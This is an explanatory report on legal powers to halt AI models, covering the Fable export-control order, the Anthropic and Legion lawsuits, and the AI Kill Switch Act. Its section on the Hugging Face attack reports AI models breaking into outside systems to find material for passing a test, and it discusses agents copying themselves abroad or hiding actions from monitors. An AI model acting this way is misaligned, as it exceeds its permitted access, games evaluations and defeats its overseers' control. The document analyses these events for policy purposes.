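Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, an injunction generally protects only the people or companies that sued. One customer could win the right to use a halted model while the order still applied to everyone else.

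### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that built its product using Fable, sued the government over the order that took Fable offline. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

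The order was addressed to Anthropic, so Legion had to show that the order had caused its losses. The government could reply that Legion was an American company and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone. Legion had a partial answer, because Mayer Brown noted that it had employees in Canada, and the order covered them directly.

Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, seven days after Legion sued, and Legion got its model back. Nothing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the withdrawal. No ruling in the case seems to have become public by early December.

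Courts normally dismiss a case once the order being challenged has been lifted. Legion could rely on an exception for defendants who stop the disputed conduct but remain free to resume it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no clear criteria for reimposing the controls. The government could reply that it lifted the order because of Anthropic's new commitments and that a second order is only a possibility.

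If the court dismisses the case on this ground, it will not decide whether using an AI model remotely is an export. Legion would also find it hard to recover any money it lost while Fable was offline, because the APA does not allow damages claims and other laws allow suits against the government for money only in limited circumstances.

### Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's label

Anthropic sued the U.S. government for designating it a supply-chain risk. The designation is not a halt order, but the resulting cases are the best evidence of how American courts review a sudden national-security order against an AI company.

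On the afternoon of February 27, Trump told all federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some agencies cut off Claude the same day. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. According to the Anthropic (2026) court brief, the company did not receive one of the written determinations until March 19, ten days after it sued.

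Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress provided different routes of review. It could challenge the designation under a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in an ordinary federal trial court, and chose one in California. The other designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains, a company has 60 days to challenge that kind of designation in the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The main steps since then have been:

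- March 26: The California court issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic, 17 days after it sued. The government appealed.
- April 8: The Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly.
- August 27: The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including free speech and due process.
- September 25: The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, 200 days after Anthropic sued.
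- October 13: Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case.

The request was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

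#### Why the interim rulings differed

The Washington judges refused to suspend the designation, although they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) and gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during an active conflict.

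A halt order would usually harm more people than the Pentagon's label did, because all of the developer's customers would lose access. But a court would weigh that harm against the government's interests. The government could point to a danger to the public as well as its own needs, so a company could not be sure of interim relief even if it showed that it would lose a great deal of money.

#### What the final rulings disagreed about

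The procurement law used in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority held that the act does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate, deceptive acts and not a supplier openly enforcing restrictions in its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary.

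The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The California judge called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

For halt orders, the courts' most important disagreement is about notice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon acted, because the government had shown no urgent reason to skip that step. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's claim that it had to act quickly. It also held that any failure to give notice under the statute was harmless, because the company later presented its objections and Hegseth rejected them on June 3, according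 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

If other courts follow the Washington ruling, an agency could halt a model first, invite the developer's objections later and use that invitation to defend the lack of notice. This protects the developer only if someone reviews those objections fairly. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth reviewed his own decision. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

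The ruling may not apply fully to halt orders, because it concerned what the government buys. The majority allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" with Claude without examining each of the Pentagon's uses of it. A court might require a more careful review from an official who wanted to stop hospitals and software companies from using the same model.

### Why the company may not sue

The customer sued over the June order, but Anthropic did not. Openly defying the order would have been risky, because a willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The company could have obeyed the order and sued, as the steel companies did in 1952, but settling was probably the better choice.

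Settling was probably at least as fast as suing would have been. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, whereas a lawsuit could have taken most of June and still left Anthropic's models offline. In March, the California court had taken 17 days to issue its injunction, and the Washington court had refused to suspend the other designation.

Anthropic also depended on the Commerce Department, which it would have been suing. Commerce could grant licenses, test the repaired safeguards and restrict the company's next model. When Legion sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

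Anthropic sued when a settlement looked less likely. Hegseth had called the Pentagon's decision final, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. TikTok also sued in 2020, when the US government was trying to shut down its American business. Companies that settled, such as OpenAI in Italy, had a reasonable chance of getting their product back.

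These settlements leave the legal questions unanswered. Commerce can use the same theory in its next letter, though another developer can point out that no court has accepted it. The uncertainty favors the government because the developer has to obey while it challenges the order. Spencer Fane advises companies that rely on AI to address government shutdowns in their contracts and make sure they can switch to another model.

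Customers and civil-liberties groups can bring cases that developers avoid, but they usually know less about the evidence, and their cases may end when the developer settles. A private settlement may also leave the public knowing little about whether the danger was real. Only an outline of Anthropic's June commitments became public.

### Reviewing an order before or after it takes effect

A judge who reviews a halt order before it takes effect can catch a mistake before anyone loses access, but the system keeps running during the review. The delay matters most when the system is an agent that can copy itself to new servers.

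Later review avoids that delay but may come too late to help the company. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and that deadline passed in early September, about three weeks before the Washington court ruled. A startup that depends on a halted model could fail within weeks, and a later court victory would not bring its customers back.

Interim relief does not remove the problem, because a judge can be wrong too. If a judge suspends an order against a dangerous model, people can use the model for months while the case continues. Refusing to suspend a mistaken order can harm the developer as much as the order itself.

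The damage from a mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than the damage from a late one. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Commerce withdrew the controls, but nobody can reliably recall an agent that has copied itself abroad. This is a good reason to halt the system before a hearing in case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent and does not object to stopping it, but a weaker one in case 1, where the developer disputes the danger and still controls all access to the model. Unless people are already using the model to cause serious harm, officials can probably wait a day for a judge to hear both sides.

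## Whether governments need a dedicated power to shut down AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to take two AI models offline, and commentators still disagree about what that showed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, concluded that Congress has to create a dedicated shutdown power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein and several critics of the order think the government can already shut down AI but has no rules for when and how to do it. Kevin Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, worries that officials will invoke emergency powers over AI before there is an emergency.

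### The attack on Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment with limited internet access. According to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, the models combined several software flaws, one of them previously unknown, and attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass the test.

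Existing powers could have done little to shorten the four days the models were loose, because no official knew about the attack, and apparently neither did OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI's announcement.

Once investigators had traced the intruder to OpenAI, a phone call would probably have been enough to stop the test, because the company had no reason to continue one that was breaking into other companies. If it had refused, a judge could have ordered the machines shut off within about a day. Commerce could have tried a DPA directive, though no court has ruled on using the DPA this way. Export controls and IEEPA would not have applied without a foreign connection, nor would Section 706 without a threat of war. California's governor could have ordered OpenAI to stop, but only by finding that break-ins at a handful of websites amounted to "extreme peril".

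A government can't use a shutdown power against an attack that nobody has noticed. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that detection is "the real bottleneck". After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three occasions since April on which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other companies, according to an op-ed that Rep. Lieu's office republished. An outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

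### Lieu and Moran's case for a new law

Representatives Lieu and Moran say that no law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to shut them down, and that no law clearly authorizes the government to order a shutdown. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

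The first gap has mattered little so far for hosted models. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos the same evening, although no law required it to have a way to do so. The second gap is more serious, because no fast federal power clearly fitted the Hugging Face attack. A statute expressly authorizing halt orders would also put them in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

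The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could then order a response proportionate to the incident. Any of four events would count, provided it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

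- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill differs from the June letter in most respects that matter to a company:

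| | Export-control letter (June 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Homeland security secretary, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Trigger | Commerce's own finding of a national-security risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Reach | Foreign users, and Americans only if the company cannot tell them apart | All users |
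| Speed | Took effect on receipt; Anthropic complied in under 5 hours | Company must carry out follow-up steps "as soon as practicable" |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a willful violation | $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing |
| Review | Federal court, on limited grounds | Petition to the department within 48 hours; appeals court in Washington within 60 days |

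The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. The department would have five days to answer a petition, and a petition it did not answer would count as refused. The bill does not exempt these orders from ordinary court review, so judges could probably consider whether an order was arbitrary, which they cannot do under the export-control law. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a developer could spend weeks negotiating to get back online, as Anthropic did.

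As written, the bill would probably not have prevented either the Hugging Face attack or the June order, though its sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both. Amazon's researchers found Fable's jailbreak through testing, and nobody reported a death or large losses. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model has escaped its developer's control, but that would stretch the definition about as far as Commerce stretched the word "export".

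Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption should end once a model escapes. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI would rely on those words. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so he probably settled the wording before he knew about the attack.

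The definition of a covered company may also be too narrow to reach new models. The company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the technology must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. If "such technology" means the particular model, neither Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified in 2026, because neither was on sale in 2025. The department could fix this when it updates its definitions by rule, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

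The bill would cover case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger, but only after something has gone wrong. It does not help in case 2, because the small firm that lost control of its agent earns too little to be covered and the company renting out the servers does not operate the agent. It also leaves out case 3, because it covers companies that provide a model as a service and not those that publish weights. Lieu's priority is closed-weight models. He said in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced ones were already hacking other companies.

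In early December the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January. Lieu wants a vote before then. If the bill expires, he can reintroduce it with more influence, since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on November 18 and will control the House from January.

### The critics who want rules for the switch

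Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act, but he thought the legal basis for the June order was plausible. He objected that Commerce had sent a "standardless" letter in a dispute over technical facts and personalities. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for it.

Other critics described the missing standards in more detail. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, asked who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that Commerce had published no criteria, given no notice and acted on a third party's claim. It called the order the mandatory approval system that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which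 makes the Firefox browser, asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks in the Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

These critics also thought the order had done more harm than good. Krikorian reports that Firefox's engineers had fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of an earlier Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had found only a small gap in hacking ability between different companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and the earlier Mythos model completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that stopping one company's model would not remove the ability to carry out such attacks. Rostoum expects allied governments to remember that Washington can cut off their access to American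 AI overnight.

Officials can reply that meeting standards takes time and that they had about a day in June. A published threshold can also go out of date or miss a danger its writers did not foresee. Krikorian concedes that the models' abilities were real and that a halt can give officials more time. But time pressure does not explain why Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, or why the administration, by Krikorian's account, told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing during the halt.

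The administration has since written a framework for reviewing new models before release. A White House official said it was ready by August 1, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the government still had not published it. Developers outside the process could not be sure which models it covered.

The Kill Switch Act would meet some of Krikorian's demands, since it has a threshold and a way to appeal. It requires the secretary to explain the decision to Congress but does not clearly require giving the company reasons. No independent technical body would check the finding before the order took effect. The department would decide the first appeal against its own order, much as Hegseth reviewed his own label on Anthropic.

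Anthropic's own proposal would require the government to go to court first. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favoritism. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model.

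That would prevent a repeat of June, when officials decided alone on evidence that Anthropic could not examine. It suits case 1 better than case 2, where the agent may already be copying itself. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic has an interest in making halts harder to order. The company said it would rewrite a provision that would override some state laws. As of early December, no member of Congress seems to have introduced the draft.

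### Frazier's case for narrower emergency powers

Frazier (October 2026) warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers based on forecasts, before any emergency occurs.

Existing law gives him a good deal of support. A president can easily declare an emergency, and Goitein counts the powers to take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval among those with an alarming potential for abuse. R Street made a similar point about the June export-control letter, arguing that any future administration can now use the same tool against any AI company it finds inconvenient.

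The Cato Institute has proposed limits on IEEPA that would require Congress to reapprove continuing programs every year and officials to get a warrant based on probable cause before freezing an American's assets. Yearly votes would make little difference to an 18-day halt. The warrant requirement would matter more if officials tried to shut down an AI agent by freezing its American owner's accounts. A judge can grant a warrant quickly when the evidence is clear, so the requirement need not prevent action in a real emergency.

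Narrowing emergency powers also has critics. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that state legislatures made a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection" when they stripped governors of authority after the pandemic. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos answer critics at another libertarian group and defend using emergency powers more widely within a framework they describe as restrictive.

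Waiting for an actual emergency is also risky in case 2, where the agent may have copied itself abroad before anyone has clear evidence.

A dedicated shutdown law could narrow official discretion, but only if it replaced the broader powers that officials might otherwise use. The Kill Switch Act adds a section to the Homeland Security Act but leaves Commerce's letters, IEEPA and Section 706 as they are. An administration that could not show a covered incident could still send an export-control letter the same day. A clause like the one in the 2011 Senate cyber bill, which ruled out internet shutdowns under any other law, would address much of what Frazier and R Street fear.

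### California's plan and Britain's amendment

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that included an AI kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea on September 18, 2026. His order told state agencies to draft new safety rules and called for experts to recommend changes to the law. The experts, named five days later, included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

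California published its recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a requirement that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as products on sale, so California might be able to act on an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The state would also gain the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

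The state cannot yet order anything under these recommendations. Legislators still have to define an emergency, decide who signs the order, and set penalties and an appeals process. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Congress could block part of the plan. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state that could not require incident reports would often learn of an incident too late to order a shutdown. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text by the end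 of the month.

A similar proposal appeared first in Britain. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let the government turn off data centers and AI models in a dire emergency. Including data centers would help in case 2, because officials could act through the company whose machines are running the agent. Several other MPs supported the amendment, as did the campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill. Parliament does not seem to have adopted it.

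### Whether a shutdown switch becomes a target

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares a required shutdown switch to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip that the National Security Agency built so that the government could read messages sent through it. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized people exploit the same access. The op-ed accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since a shutdown switch puts services at risk rather than secrets. But banks, power grids and water systems increasingly use AI agents, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could interrupt all of them at once. Marlin, who supports the law in principle, warned that criminals might steal the switch, forge an order or demand a ransom.

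The bill's backers have mostly responded to the complaint that it would slow the industry down, rather than explaining how to protect the shutdown switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Moran argued that responsible development means making sure people can still control what they build.

The text of the bill supports a better defense, because the company would hold the switch and the government would send it an order. Anyone who runs a hosted model must already be able to turn it off, so the bill would add less new risk than the Clipper Chip did. The department would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to keep a backup system ready.

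A forged order is the harder problem. A company facing a penalty of $20 million a day will not want to spend long checking whether an order is real, and an AI agent might be able to write a convincing fake. The bill does not require any way to verify orders. Within 180 days, CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, which could include a verification method. A central check like the one for mobile-network shutdowns might take only minutes.

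CyberScoop also warns that a required kill switch would drive foreign customers away from American AI. But the June order already showed those customers that Washington could cut them off, so the damage does not depend on the bill. Publishing the conditions for a shutdown and allowing appeals might even reassure them.

### Whether shutdowns discourage disclosure

R Street asked whether the government would now have a kill switch "every time a vulnerability surfaces". That prospect would worry any company that invites outsiders to look for flaws. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, yet Anthropic lost both models within about a day of Amazon's report reaching the White House. Another developer might respond by hiring fewer outside testers or making them sign stricter confidentiality agreements.

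There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack five weeks after the June order, and Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. Hugging Face had already reported its breach, so OpenAI might have had trouble keeping its part secret. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, since it came from a search of its own records.

The testing exemption in the Kill Switch Act would let a company look for dangerous behavior without giving the government grounds for a shutdown. CyberScoop criticizes the exemption for leaving out the kind of incident that prompted the bill. Congress could keep the protection and still cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face by ending the exemption when a model reaches systems outside the test.

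The reporting rules are less reassuring. They encourage companies to report, because the department would have to consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine, and the reports would be exempt from public-records requests. But reporting a covered incident also gives the secretary the evidence needed to order a shutdown, which a company could avoid by deciding that an ambiguous event did not count.

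Harsh penalties for concealment help only if someone else is likely to discover it, as another agency did in the Cruise case. If a model hides something from its monitors inside a company's own data center, there may be no one else who could discover it.
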